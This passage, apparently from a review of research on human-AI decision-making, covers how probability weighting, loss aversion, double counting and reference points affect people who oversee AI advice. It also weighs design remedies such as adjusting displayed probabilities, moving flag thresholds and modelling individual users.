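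A user who doesn't know how accurate the tool is may behave the same way. If they start from a guess of 50% and adjust too little, they will overrate a bad tool and underrate a good one, even if they weigh known odds without distortion. A researcher can't separate these explanations from the pattern of use alone, and would have to ask users how accurate they think the tool is or tell them its accuracy.

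Loss aversion also seems to affect how people feel about assistance. Quinn and Cockburn built a model in which users treat lost progress on a task as a loss, and tested it on interfaces whose help sometimes fails. The model predicted that users would be averse to lost progress in one experiment but not in another, and both predictions held.

### Does a possible loss make people trust AI less?

In *Humans' Use of AI Assistance*, Bockstedt and Buckman (2025) let people delegate a task to a human or an AI assistant. When good performance earned money, participants strongly preferred the human, even after seeing that the AI did better. When poor performance cost them money they already had, they delegated to both at similar rates. The result held for tasks of different complexity and different amounts of money. Bockstedt and Buckman attribute it to greater situational awareness, meaning that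 people who stand to lose something pay closer attention to the task.

A German experiment found the opposite. In *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub*, Bizer, Filiz and colleagues (2024) had 200 students earn money in a tedious coding task. Half received €5 in cash and then risked losing €3 of it on an investment. The other half received €2 and could gain another €3. Each student chose whether an algorithm or a human expert would make the investment, knowing that the algorithm had a 70% chance of the better outcome and the expert 60%.

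| | Chose the expert | Chose the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Possible loss of €3 | 23% | 77% |
| Possible gain of €3 | 9% | 91% |

The 14-percentage-point difference is statistically significant (p = 0.007), though with 100 students in each group the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4 to 24 points. Bizer and colleagues had expected students to be more willing to use the algorithm when they faced a possible loss.

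Cumulative prospect theory can't explain why anyone chose the expert. Both options lead to the same two amounts, and the algorithm makes the better one more likely. A person who fits the theory therefore prefers the algorithm, whatever their weighting curve and however strongly they feel losses.

Allowing for mistakes in the theory makes the result more puzzling. People choose less consistently when two options feel almost equally good, but with the 1992 parameters, the algorithm's advantage in subjective value is larger when students can lose money (0.38) than when they can gain it (0.16). Mistakes should therefore be rarer in the loss group. When the logit rule, a standard model of noisy choice, is tuned to match the 9% who chose the expert in the gain group, it predicts less than 1% in the loss group. It predicts fewer mistakes in the loss group for any loss aversion factor above 1, including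 the average of 1.8 to 2.1 that Bizer and colleagues report from a meta-analysis of 607 estimates.

Bizer and colleagues suggest that a loss feels more serious than a missed gain and that people turn to a human when the consequences seem serious. They cite two earlier experiments by their research group, in which people avoided algorithms more often when the stakes were higher. On this view, people care who makes the decision as well as what they receive, and prospect theory has no term for who decides.

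They also review a 2023 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which the difference between gains and losses affected how much people trusted a human's recommendation but not how much they trusted a computer's.

The tasks differ enough that all three findings could be right. Bizer and colleagues told their students the odds, and only 16% chose the human expert overall, so the students had little preference for humans that a possible loss could remove. Bockstedt and Buckman's participants strongly preferred humans at the start. Still, a designer can't count on a loss frame to make an overseer use a machine more, and it may make the overseer use it less.

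### Human groups with AI helpers

Prospect theory did better in an experiment that tested whether it could predict a group's choices. In *Modeling Human-AI Team Decision Making*, Ye, Bullo and colleagues (2022) gave 45 multiple-choice questions, each with four possible answers, to 30 teams of four people. The questions covered subjects such as history and science. Members first answered alone, then saw each other's answers and discussed them by text chat.

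The team could then consult one of four AI agents, which gave correct answers at fixed rates between 60% and 90%. Teams knew only that each agent was right at least half the time, but they saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which agents were more accurate. Teams gained 4 points for a correct answer, lost 1 for a wrong one, and lost 1 for consulting an agent.

Ye and colleagues compared two ways of predicting what a team would do. One used Bayes' rule to estimate each person's and each agent's accuracy from their record so far. The other weighted people's answers by how much influence team members said they had on each other. Each had one version that maximised expected points and another that added prospect theory. For the prospect theory versions, they fitted five parameters to each team's choices on 30 questions. They then tested all the models on the remaining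 15.

The next table shows how well each model predicted the team's first decision, which was whether to give one of the four answers or consult one of the four agents. The last column shows the typical probability that the model assigned to the team's actual choice, calculated from a second score in the paper's appendix.

| Model | Main score (lower is better) | Appendix score (lower is better) | Probability given to the actual choice |
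|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 2.08 | 2.08 | 13% |
| Bayes' rule | 1.08 | 1.28 | 28% |
| Bayes' rule with prospect theory | 0.55 | 1.16 | 31% |
| Influence | 1.14 | 1.17 | 31% |
| Influence with prospect theory | 0.57 | 1.11 | 33% |

Adding prospect theory halves the error on the main score but helps only a little on the appendix score, where the influence model without prospect theory does about as well as the Bayesian model with it.

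The two scores give different results because the main one rewards confident predictions, even when they are wrong. If the option a model rates most likely matches the team's choice, the main score depends only on how concentrated the model's probabilities are. If it doesn't match, the penalty is capped at a low value. A model that puts almost all its probability on the wrong option, but ranks the team's actual choice second, scores about 0.69, which is better than the Bayesian model's 1.08. The appendix uses the usual logarithmic score, which heavily penalises confident mistakes.

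The prospect theory models also had a loss aversion factor that could be as high as 10. A high factor stretches the differences between options and makes the predicted choice more certain. The other models couldn't adjust this certainty, so some of the improvement may come from the extra freedom instead of from loss aversion or probability weighting. A fairer comparison would give the simpler models one adjustable parameter for how consistently a team picks the best option. Ye and colleagues don't report the fitted values, so readers can't check whether the teams' weighting curves had the usual shape.

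The payoffs also make loss aversion hard to detect. Suppose a team is 50% sure of its own answer and would adopt whatever the agent says. To maximise expected points, it should consult the agent only if the agent is right more than 70% of the time. With the 1992 value function and undistorted probabilities, the threshold is still 70%, because a wrong answer is a loss whether or not the team asks for help. Adding a Prelec curve with an α of 0.65 raises the threshold to 76%, so probability weighting should make such a team slightly too reluctant to ask.

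Teams consulted an agent on about a quarter of the questions and mostly followed its answers. In the influence model, the fitted weight on the agent's answer was 0.9, compared with 0.1 for the team's original answers. A Bayesian model that ignored the agent predicted the final answer no better than chance. Teams probably asked for help mainly when they were unsure, so these results don't show that they trusted AI too much.

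This result does count against Seo and colleagues' assumption that the final decider treats every adviser as only as well informed as the decider. These teams treated an agent they had chosen as much better informed than themselves. They also had 45 rounds of feedback, while the final decider in the model gets none. Prospect theory added nothing to the predictions at this stage, because every answer carried the same reward and penalty.

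In an earlier project, from 2020, Minae Kwon and colleagues gave robots a model of their human partner based on cumulative prospect theory. In one task, the partner chose between building a stable tower of cups and a more efficient one that might fall. The model predicted people's risky choices better than the usual assumption that people are rational apart from random errors, and collaboration became safer and more efficient. These partners were choosing between gambles, which the theory was designed to describe, whereas an overseer who judges whether a machine is right has a different task.

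### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also misuse advice without distorting any probability. A manager who sees a flag from the program and then reads a worrying report may treat them as two separate warnings, even though both come from the same pressure gauge. Economists call this correlation neglect.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows how large the mistake can be when a condition is rare. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy patients. A flag from one of them raises the probability of disease to 6.5%. If their errors are independent, flags from both raise it to 83%.

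But if the doctor and the AI rely on the same evidence and always flag the same patients, the second flag adds no information, so the probability is still 6.5%. A doctor who overlooks this puts it at 83%, whereas a Prelec curve with an α of 0.65 would turn 6.5% into about 15%. For rare conditions, double counting can therefore distort a probability much more than a typical weighting curve does.

Amin and colleagues analyse the problem in a model where a person estimates an unknown quantity. The person and the AI each average a set of cues from a common pool. The overlap s is the share of the AI's cues that the person already has. The person knows how accurate both sources are but treats them as independent. Let τ₀ be the precision of the prior, τ_H that of the person's information and τ_A that of the AI's, where precision is 1 divided by the variance. The expected squared error is then

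1/T + 2sτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

Working alone, the person has an error of 1/(τ₀ + τ_H). Comparing the two expressions shows that the AI's advice helps only if

τ_A > (τ₀ + τ_H)(2s − 1)

If the person already knows less than half of the AI's information, the right-hand side is negative and any AI helps. If they know more than half, a weak AI makes them perform worse. The next table applies the formulas to an overlap of 0.67, with τ₀ = τ_H = 1.

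| AI's precision | Person alone | AI alone | Person who double counts | Person who allows for the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.511 | 0.491 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.488 | 0.462 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.463 | 0.427 |

Someone who double counts does best to ignore the weakest AI, use the middle one as an adviser, and leave the decision to the strongest. If the person allows for the overlap, advice is the best arrangement in every row.

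Publishing an AI's error rates doesn't always prevent its advice from doing harm. In Seo and colleagues' model, advice can't leave a final decider worse off if they know the true prior and the adviser's true error rates, and if errors are independent. In Amin and colleagues' model, people know the AI's precision exactly, but a weak AI still harms them.

The framework is theoretical, but it draws on experiments. Amin and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues, in which AI predictions made radiologists' diagnoses worse in some cases, as evidence of correlation neglect. Radiologists and an AI that look at the same X-ray probably use much of the same information. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) summarises the same experiment as showing that high-quality predictions did not improve accuracy, because doctors gave them the wrong weight.

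### Recommendations as reference points

A recommendation may change what people want as well as what they believe. The economists Bryce McLaughlin and Jann Spiess model a decision-maker who treats the algorithm's recommendation as the default and sees a downside to departing from it. For example, a judge who releases a defendant against the algorithm's advice may face more blame if the defendant reoffends. McLaughlin and Spiess also base the idea on loss aversion, with the recommendation as the reference point. In their model, decision-makers follow recommendations too often.

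Suppose calling in a sound truck and failing to call in a faulty one are normally equally bad, but either error feels 2.25 times as bad when it goes against the program's advice. If the program flags a truck, the manager calls it in when the probability of a fault is above 1/(1 + 2.25), or 31%. Without a flag, the probability has to exceed 2.25/(1 + 2.25), or 69%. A manager who puts the probability at 50% after taking all the evidence into account will therefore still follow the program's recommendation.

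Loss aversion canceled out for the manager who worked without a recommendation, but it doesn't here, because it applies only to errors made when going against the advice.

### Wrong beliefs about what the AI can do

Sometimes people handle the information sensibly but are mistaken about the AI. According to *Human Learning about AI*, people expect an AI to perform as a human would. They may reject a strong AI for mistakes no competent person would make. If a program misses an obvious fault, a manager may conclude that it can't detect subtle ones either, although the two abilities may be largely unrelated in a machine.

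People can also trust AI too much when they misjudge what it can do. *Human Learning about AI* cites a 2023 experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which highly trained consultants had access to GPT-4, then a leading language model. When the consultants misjudged whether GPT-4 could do a task, using it made them less productive overall.

In 2024, Ziyang Guo, Yifan Wu, Jason Hartline and Jessica Hullman proposed a way to separate two sources of loss. People may follow the AI too often or too rarely, or they may follow it in the wrong cases. The method compares a person with an ideal decider who follows the AI equally often but picks the best cases.

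Suppose a manager and a program disagree about 100 trucks. For 50 of them, the program has good data and is right 90% of the time, and for the other 50 it has poor data and is right 30% of the time. The manager follows the program in 70 cases chosen at random.

| Decider | Correct decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Follows the program only when its data are good | 80 |
| Follows it in 70 cases, chosen as well as possible | 72 |
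| Follows it in 70 cases, chosen at random | 54 |

The manager loses 8 correct decisions by following the program too often and 18 by failing to recognise when it is likely to be wrong. A distorted prior mainly causes the smaller loss here, because it changes how much evidence the manager demands without making them worse at reading it. Correcting only the manager's probabilities would therefore leave most of the loss.

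### How could an experiment tell these explanations apart?

Almost every account in this section can explain why people rely too much on a machine, so counting how often they follow bad advice does little to show which account is right. A better experiment would change one thing at a time and check whether the error remains. The next table shows what each account predicts, assuming that it alone explains the error and that one of the two possible mistakes is worse than the other.

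| Cause of the error | State the AI's exact accuracy | Give the AI only evidence the person lacks | State the correct final probability, keep the recommendation | State the correct final probability, drop the recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighting in the choice, as in Tversky and Kahneman | Remains | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Distorted prior, as in Seo and colleagues | Remains | Remains | Disappears | Disappears |
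| Wrong belief about the AI's accuracy | Disappears | Remains | Disappears | Disappears |
| Double counting | Remains | Disappears | Disappears | Disappears |
| Recommendation as reference point | Remains | Remains | Remains | Disappears |

No two rows are the same, so an experiment with all four changes could in principle identify the cause. The costs must be unequal, because otherwise the first row would predict no error.

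People may have several of these problems at once, which would make a partial improvement harder to interpret. They might also not believe the accuracy or the final probability that the experimenter states. Asking them for their own estimate before they decide would help check this, though the question may make them think harder than they otherwise would.

The experiments cover only small parts of the table. Bizer and colleagues told students each option's chance of success, which rules out ignorance of the odds if the students believed what they were told. The students also had no evidence of their own to double count. The remaining explanation is a preference about who decides, which needs its own row in the table.

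### Judging a case before or after the AI

Experiments on the timing of advice vary when the person sees the AI's judgement, but the person always makes the final decision, so these experiments don't test the theoretical rule about which agent should decide last. The timing makes no difference to someone who follows Bayes' rule, because the same evidence leads to the same belief in any order.

For real people, it matters whether they make their own judgement before seeing the AI's. In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues reported a test in which 19 veterinary radiologists used an AI to help them look for abnormalities in animals' X-rays. In one procedure, the radiologists saw the AI's findings from the start. In the other, they recorded a provisional judgement first. Those who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also rated it as less useful and,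 when they disagreed with it, were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. Recording a judgement first didn't make the task take longer.

In Guo and colleagues' terms, judging first changed how often the radiologists relied on the AI, but there was no sign that they became better at telling when to rely on it. The added independence helps a team when the AI is poor, but causes it to miss correct advice when the AI is very good.

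The result is also relevant to base-rate neglect, which predicts that radiologists who see the AI's finding first will be less influenced by it, because they discount it along with the rest of the prior. Radiologists who judge first would discount their own view instead, so the AI would influence them more.

Fogliato and colleagues found instead that the AI had more influence when it came first, which looks more like anchoring, where people stay too close to the first answer they see. But the radiologists who judged first had also written down an answer, which they may have been reluctant to change. An experiment that had people study the image first without recording anything would show how much of the effect comes from that reluctance.

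Nineteen specialists is also a small sample. The safest inference for a workshop is that the manager's decisions will depend on whether the flag appears before or after the driver's report, and none of the team models includes this order.

### When faults are rare

An overseer of a good machine may check hundreds of correct outputs for each wrong one. The closest evidence comes from people who search images without an AI. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

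Even a perfect decider would miss a larger share of targets as they become rarer, because the likelihood ratio test then requires stronger evidence. A rise in people's misses therefore need not come from carelessness or from a closed-minded belief that ignores unlikely events, although it can look like either. Suppose a decider has normally distributed evidence and equal costs for misses and false alarms, and both error rates are 7% when half the pictures contain a target. If only 1% of the pictures contain one, the rule with the lowest Bayes risk misses 53% of the targets.

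By that standard, people who miss 30% look for rare targets too readily, as an open-minded person would. The comparison is rough because people searching a picture can also miss a tool by giving up before they reach it. Still, it shows that researchers can't diagnose an overseer's bias from a high miss rate for rare faults alone. They also need to know the false alarm rate and how serious each kind of error is.

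The relative harm of misses and false alarms often matters more than the bias. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best threshold at a fault rate of 1% is the same as when the two errors are equally harmful and the fault rate is 50%. The same decider should miss only 7% of faults, so a miss rate of 30% would be far too high. For an overseer who has come to expect no faults, a reminder of how harmful a miss is may be more useful than a lesson in probability.

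Oversight also depends on factors unrelated to probabilities, such as how the AI is described. Wiles and co-authors surveyed 1,261 managers and had them check drafts that contained deliberate errors. Some managers read that the drafts came from an "AI tool" and others that they came from an "AI employee". In organisations that already list AI on their organisation chart, managers caught 16% fewer errors with the "employee" label. In other organisations, the label had little effect.

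The managers who caught fewer errors also assigned more responsibility to the AI and less to themselves. The label changed neither the drafts nor the company's loss from an error, so a model with a fixed weighting curve and fixed losses would predict no difference. The theory could account for the finding if the label reduces the manager's personal loss from a missed error, because the manager now shares the blame. The manager would then be less willing to take time to check at the same estimated probability of an error.

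## What can a designer do about a human who weights probabilities?

A designer who expects an overseer to weight probabilities can alter the numbers on the screen, change when the machine raises a flag, or build a machine that predicts what the overseer will do. All three require some knowledge of the person, and they differ most in what happens if the designer misjudges that person.

| Remedy | How it works | What the designer must know | If the assumed curve is wrong |
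|---|---|---|---|
| Alter the displayed probability | The person's distortion cancels the alteration | The person's curve, and accurate probabilities | The person acts on a false number |
| Move the flag threshold | The machine's flags suit the person's belief | The base rate, both noise levels, and the person's belief at that base rate | The flags are slightly less useful |
| Estimate each person's curve | The person's own choices replace the population average | Many choices by the same person | Chance patterns look like a personal bias |
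| Plan with the theory | The machine predicts the person's choice and prepares for it | The person's options, payoffs, reference point and curve | The machine prepares for the wrong choice |

### Altering the displayed number

If people treat a displayed 91% as 80%, a designer who wants to convey 80% could display 91%. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues tested this idea in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) and presented a short version at the 2026 AAMAS conference on autonomous agents. They started with a calibrated model, one whose 80% forecasts come true about 80% of the time, and passed its probabilities through the inverse of Tversky and Kahneman's weighting curve. They set the curve's parameter γ to 0.71, a value that an international survey had found for Americans.

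To correct a probability of 80%, the designer looks for the number whose weight is 0.80. On this curve, 90% has a weight of 0.788 and 91% has a weight of 0.801, so the display should show about 91%. The inverse has no simple formula, so Nizri and colleagues used an approximation:

w⁻¹(p) ≈ p^(1/γ) / (p^(1/γ) + (1 − p)^(1/γ))^(1/γ)

For p = 0.8, the numerator is 0.730 and the denominator is 0.774, which gives 94% instead of 91%. The next table compares the approximation with the exact inverse.

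| Calibrated probability | Exact inverse | Approximation | Weight of the approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.10 |
| 50% | 56% | 56% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 91% | 94% | 0.85 |
| 90% | 97% | 99.8% | 0.985 |
| 95% | 99% | 100.7% | – |

Nizri and colleagues report an average error of less than one percentage point for their approximate inverse of the weighting function, but most of that error is at the top of the scale. If they used the formula as printed, a borrower with a 90% chance of repaying appeared to have a 99.8% chance. Above about 91%, the formula gives more than 100%, so a display would have to cap the result. A designer can avoid these errors by calculating the exact inverse numerically.

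In one experiment, 150 online workers saw forecasts of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 workers playing loan officers rated how likely they were to approve a loan, then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could revise the rating. Each person judged 20 cases and saw the outcome after each one.

Each participant saw one of five displays: the neural network's raw probabilities, calibrated probabilities, a corrected version of either, or corrected probabilities followed by random outcomes. Reported trust was lowest with random outcomes and did not differ significantly among the other four displays. The correlation between people's ratings and the predictions was highest for probabilities that were both calibrated and corrected. The difference was significant in every comparison except the one with corrected raw probabilities in the loan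 task. Calibration without correction made almost no difference to the correlation.

A higher correlation doesn't necessarily mean better decisions. The correction spreads most probabilities further apart, which can raise the correlation by itself. Suppose a person's ratings depend equally on the displayed number and on random noise, giving a correlation of 0.71. Stretching the displayed numbers by 30% raises it to 0.79 without making the person better at handling probabilities. Nizri and colleagues argue that the random outcomes rule out an effect of the displayed numbers alone, but people may have learned to ignore forecasts that kept failing. A display that stretched the probabilities evenly, without using prospect theory, would be a better control.

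The bonuses in the loan task also measured success directly. On average, participants earned the most by giving the highest rating whenever repayment was more likely than not, and the lowest rating otherwise. If the probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, the ratings of someone who followed this rule perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.87 with the probabilities. Comparing the bonuses people earned with each display would show whether the correction helped them decide.

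The correction also depends on the curve and on which event the display describes. The exact inverse of 80% is 91% with a γ of 0.71, but 95% with Tversky and Kahneman's γ of 0.61 for gains. With a γ of 0.71, the display would show an 80% chance of rain as 91%, but it would show the matching 20% chance of dry weather as 14%, which implies an 86% chance of rain.

The greatest danger is that a person will take the adjusted probability at face value. At Scania's prices, the workshop manager should call in a truck when the chance of a fault exceeds about 2%. The exact inverse of the weighting function, extended to probabilities this small, would display a 2% chance as 0.4%. A manager who knows the 2% rule and believes the display would then act only when the true chance reached 5.8%. At a true chance of 5%, the manager would leave the truck on the road, which costs 25 units on average, while a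 check costs 10.

### Moving the flag threshold

The designer can instead keep every displayed number accurate and change how much evidence the machine needs before it raises a flag. Seo and colleagues' two-agent model gives an example with a true prior of 0.3, noise of 1 and equal costs. A typical open-minded person treats the prior as 0.37, and the best machine for this person uses 0.33. This moves the machine's cut-off from −0.35 to −0.19, so it raises slightly fewer flags.

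The gain is less than one error per thousand decisions, but misjudging the person also does little harm. If the same machine works with someone who has an accurate belief, the formulas give a Bayes risk of 0.2197, compared with 0.2214 for an unadjusted machine. With a closed-minded person whose belief is 0.23, the risk is 0.2200 instead of 0.2228. All three people benefit from a somewhat open-minded adviser and differ only in how open-minded it should be.

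Moving the threshold also works when the typical person knows the machine's true error rates. The machine's best belief then rises to about 0.41, and the team's risk is about 0.222, almost the same as with the uninformed person. The designer does have to recalculate the threshold, because the machine tuned for the uninformed person would give a risk of 0.224. For rare events, moving the threshold is still a weak remedy.

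Sometimes a designer does best to send the human no advice, as in the case of double counting that Amin and colleagues analyse. That result does not depend on probability weighting, so a designer who withheld advice because of an assumed weighting curve could be solving the wrong problem.

*Persuading Risk-Conscious Agents* (2022) concerns the more general question of what to reveal to someone who doesn't maximise expected utility, with cumulative prospect theory as one example. In the standard theory of persuasion, the sender chooses a rule that links the facts to the messages, and the receiver knows the rule. A published flag threshold meets this condition, but an altered probability that looks like an ordinary one doesn't, because the receiver is mistaken about the rule.

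### Estimating one person's curve

Both remedies would work better if the designer knew how each person weights probabilities. *Prospect Theory in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), a pilot study, varied the probability of a robot's actions while people worked in physical contact with it. Its stated aim is to design controllers that adapt to each person's behaviour. But estimating an individual's probability weighting curve takes a lot of data.

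Suppose a designer watches someone decide alone, with a prior of 0.3, noise of 1 and equal costs. A person with an accurate belief chooses hypothesis 1 in 83% of cases, while the typical open-minded person does so in 75%. The designer would need about 190 decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the 5% significance level. This assumes that the designer already knows how noisy the person's evidence is and that the person doesn't change along the way. The evidence on learning from experience makes the second assumption doubtful.

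Even then, the designer has learned only one point on the curve. Estimating both α and β requires at least two different priors, and a workshop with a stable fault rate provides only one. But the designer may not need the rest of the curve. If the designer eventually learns which trucks were faulty, they can work out the manager's noise and cut-off from the manager's rates of false alarms and misses. This is enough to adjust the machine without assuming prospect theory.

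The cut-off doesn't show why the manager behaves this way. A manager who underestimates the fault rate and one who worries less about breakdowns can have the same cut-off. The difference is unimportant for predicting their decisions, but it matters to anyone who wants to correct them.

*Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) also concerns learning from decisions without fitting a weighting curve. It proves that perfect alignment between an AI's confidence and people's confidence in their own predictions makes it possible to learn the best decision policy more efficiently. The result is theoretical, and real confidence ratings won't be perfectly aligned.

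When data are scarce, a designer can combine the estimate for one person with the population average. Suppose a few choices suggest an α of 1.2, while the typical value is 0.65. If the measurement error is as large as the real variation between people on a logarithmic scale, the best estimate is midway between the two values on that scale, or 0.88. The person who appeared closed-minded is therefore more likely to be mildly open-minded.

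In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) asked 30 people whether they would drive through a yellow light or stop. Most chose to stop even when the light had only a 5% chance of turning red, although driving on had the higher expected payoff. The usual model of a rational person who makes random errors can't produce this result, because it always gives the better option a probability of at least 50%. Prospect theory can, and it fitted these choices much better. When stopping was the better option, the two models fitted about equally well.

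In a second task, 50 people chose between a stable tower of cups, worth 20 points, and an unstable one, worth 105 points but with an 80% chance of collapse. Most preferred the stable tower, although the unstable one had a slightly higher expected payoff of 21 points. Kwon and colleagues fitted both models to these choices, then measured the fit on the same choices. To explain a single percentage, the prospect theory model had six adjustable parameters and the simpler model had one.

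With its 1992 parameters, prospect theory predicts the opposite choice. A 20% chance has a weight of 0.26, so the unstable tower has a subjective value of 15.7 and the stable one 14.0. The fitted model must therefore have used different parameters. One possible reason is the description-experience gap, since people learned the chance of collapse from five videos, only one of which showed the unstable tower succeeding. Kwon and colleagues warn that a robot could overfit with too little data.

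Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020), in *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, watch two simulated agents cross a room and infer what each agent wants, how it weights probabilities, and how many steps ahead it reasons about the other agent. Their method recovers these quantities more accurately than one that ignores attitudes to risk. But the simulated agents follow the model that the method assumes, and real people may not. If they don't, the method could return an unusual weighting curve for someone who actually has an unusual goal.

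### Letting the machine plan around the person

A machine can adapt to a person's distorted weighting of probabilities without correcting it. In the laboratory part of the study by Kwon and colleagues, ten people built cup towers with a robot arm. When the robot modelled its partner as maximising expected points, it often reached for the cup the partner wanted. When it used the prospect theory model, it stayed out of the way. The people still built the tower with the lower expected payoff, but the pairs finished it faster.

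Planning becomes harder when choices follow one another. A Markov decision process is a standard model of such a sequence. At each step the agent chooses an action, and chance determines where that action leads. Brihaye and colleagues developed algorithms that find the plan with the highest value under cumulative prospect theory. The algorithms first compute which probability distributions over final outcomes a plan can achieve, then search these for the one that a person who fits the theory would like best.

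In the example, the theory gives the safe bet a value of 11.07 and the riskier one a value of 10.19. With longer sequences, the best plan may be randomised, but it never needs to depend on how the agent reached its current state. Finding that plan can take exponential time in the worst case, because the theory's value function and weighting curve make the problem non-convex, so a plan that no small change can improve may still be far from the best.

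Brihaye and colleagues apply the theory once, to the final outcome of a plan, while Tian and colleagues apply it at every step. The two methods can give different predictions. Suppose a person wins a prize only after passing one stage with a 50% chance and another with a 10% chance. The overall chance is 5%, and the 1992 curve for gains gives that a weight of 0.13. If the person weights each stage separately, the combined weight is 0.42 × 0.19, or 0.08. A designer therefore needs to know whether people judge the whole sequence or one step at a time, as well as how they weight probabilities.

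In some settings the person also reacts to the machine. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) simulated seven simple two-player games in which the AI maximised its average payoff. One kind of simulated human knew the payoffs and played the best reply, while another learned from experience and chose using prospect theory. No real people took part, and the stated purpose was to compare preferences, not to predict behaviour.

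In the Prisoner's Dilemma, almost all pairs ended up betraying each other, as standard theory predicts. In repeated games of Matching Pennies, where one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ, some players came to choose one side about 90% of the time. This barely changed their payoffs, because every strategy earns the same against an opponent who plays both sides equally often.

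The learning humans did worse in Battle of the Sexes, where both players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. However, Waldner and colleagues found no clear advantage for the AI across the games. A designer therefore can't assume that a machine will easily exploit a partner who weights probabilities, or that a change in someone's behaviour will reduce what they earn.

A machine can also learn its partner's attitude to risk while they work together. In *Risk-Sensitive Theory of Mind*, Smith and Zhang (2025) built an agent that infers this attitude and adapts to it. In simulations, it coordinated better than an agent that assumed a rational partner.

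A related study by Smith and Zhang (*Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind*, 2025) examined what happens when a robot misjudges its human partner's attitude to risk. Games took longer, and the human's actions became less predictable. Teams with a risk-averse human took more risks, and teams with a risk-seeking human took fewer, so the robot was working against its partner's preferences. Real participants also found the robot less trustworthy, and their trust fell over time. Smith and Zhang want robots to account for their uncertainty about the person when planning, which would limit the harm from a confident but wrong inference.

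### Predicting a distortion or adopting it

A robot can use prospect theory as a forecast, expecting its partner to avoid a risky tower, or as a goal, avoiding the tower on the partner's behalf. The mathematics can be the same in both cases. Brihaye and colleagues write that a theory of this kind can "predict or prescribe" decisions. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) develops methods for training a machine to maximise the theory's value directly.

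Their two bets show what adopting the distortion can cost. A person choosing once may reasonably take the safe bet, giving up €4.30 on average for more certainty. But if a machine makes the same choice 100 times, always taking the safe bet leaves the person with less money about 94% of the time. Someone who thought about the total would probably want the machine to take the riskier bet, even if they would choose the safe one each time themselves.

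*Risk-Sensitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Network Aggregative Markov Games* (2024) mentions another use. A designer who can calculate what people with distorted probabilities will do can guide them towards strategies that suit their preferences, or change their surroundings to steer them towards an outcome that someone else wants. In the workshop, the company pays for the breakdowns, so it has good reason to predict the manager's distortion but little reason to build it into the machine's objective.

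### Is it acceptable to give people the wrong number?

Seo and colleagues observe in their paper on star arrangements that an organiser could lower the risk of the final decision by giving advisers a false prior, for example through biased training data. The advisers would not notice that their own decisions had become worse.

In the example with two advisers and a true prior of 0.3, the best false belief of 0.396, together with a matching belief for the machine, prevents about six final errors per thousand. By the same formulas, each adviser's own error rate rises from 25.3% to 26.5%, about 12 more errors per thousand. Seo and colleagues describe crowdworkers who want to be accurate to keep a good reputation on the platform. These workers would unknowingly give up some of their own accuracy for an improvement that benefits someone else.

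Altering numbers is easier to justify when it helps the person who sees them. No display is neutral, since people also respond to its layout and to the order of events. If the true probability is 80% and someone reliably understands 91% as 80%, showing 91% could inform them more accurately. Nizri and colleagues also describe work by Vodrahalli and co-authors (2022) in which people made more accurate final decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it should have.

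This defence of altering the number assumes that the person misunderstands it. If they understand it and only give it less weight when choosing, as in Tversky and Kahneman's account, altering it gives them a false belief to override a preference. A designer can't tell which is happening from a curve measured with lotteries.

People also use a displayed probability for more than one purpose. A loan officer might compare it with the bank's records, put it in a report or pass it to a colleague with a different weighting curve. If the designer has adjusted the probability to offset the officer's own weighting, it will be wrong for each of these uses.

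The correction also stops working once people understand it. Someone who knows the formula can read a displayed 91% as 80%, and then weight that 80% as 0.68, as they would with an honest display. Exaggerating further doesn't help if they know the new formula too. Someone who knows only that the numbers are false may start to discount all of them, including those the designer hasn't changed much.

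Users can discover the alteration without being told. If a display shows 94% on days with an 80% chance of rain, one in five of those days will be dry, rather than the roughly one in seventeen that the display implies. About 30 such days would usually be enough for a statistical test to detect the difference. Participants in the study by Nizri and colleagues saw only 20 forecasts, at many different probabilities, so their steady trust is little evidence of how users would respond after months of use. Nizri and colleagues also cite Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), who found that a model's stated and observed accuracy affected trust more than the confidence it displayed. An experiment that disclosed the alteration to half of the users would test the remedy more directly.

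The gain that Seo and colleagues found doesn't require deception. In their model, an adviser's cut-off depends only on the product of the prior odds and the cost ratio, so raising an adviser's belief from 0.3 to 0.396 has the same effect as telling them the true prior and making a false alarm 1.53 times as costly to them as a miss. An organiser could announce that payment rule openly, and the advisers would cast the same votes. They would also no longer lose by casting them, because the organiser would reward the votes that help the team. Advisers who weight probabilities would need a different ratio, but the organiser could adjust it openly, using the votes they cast.
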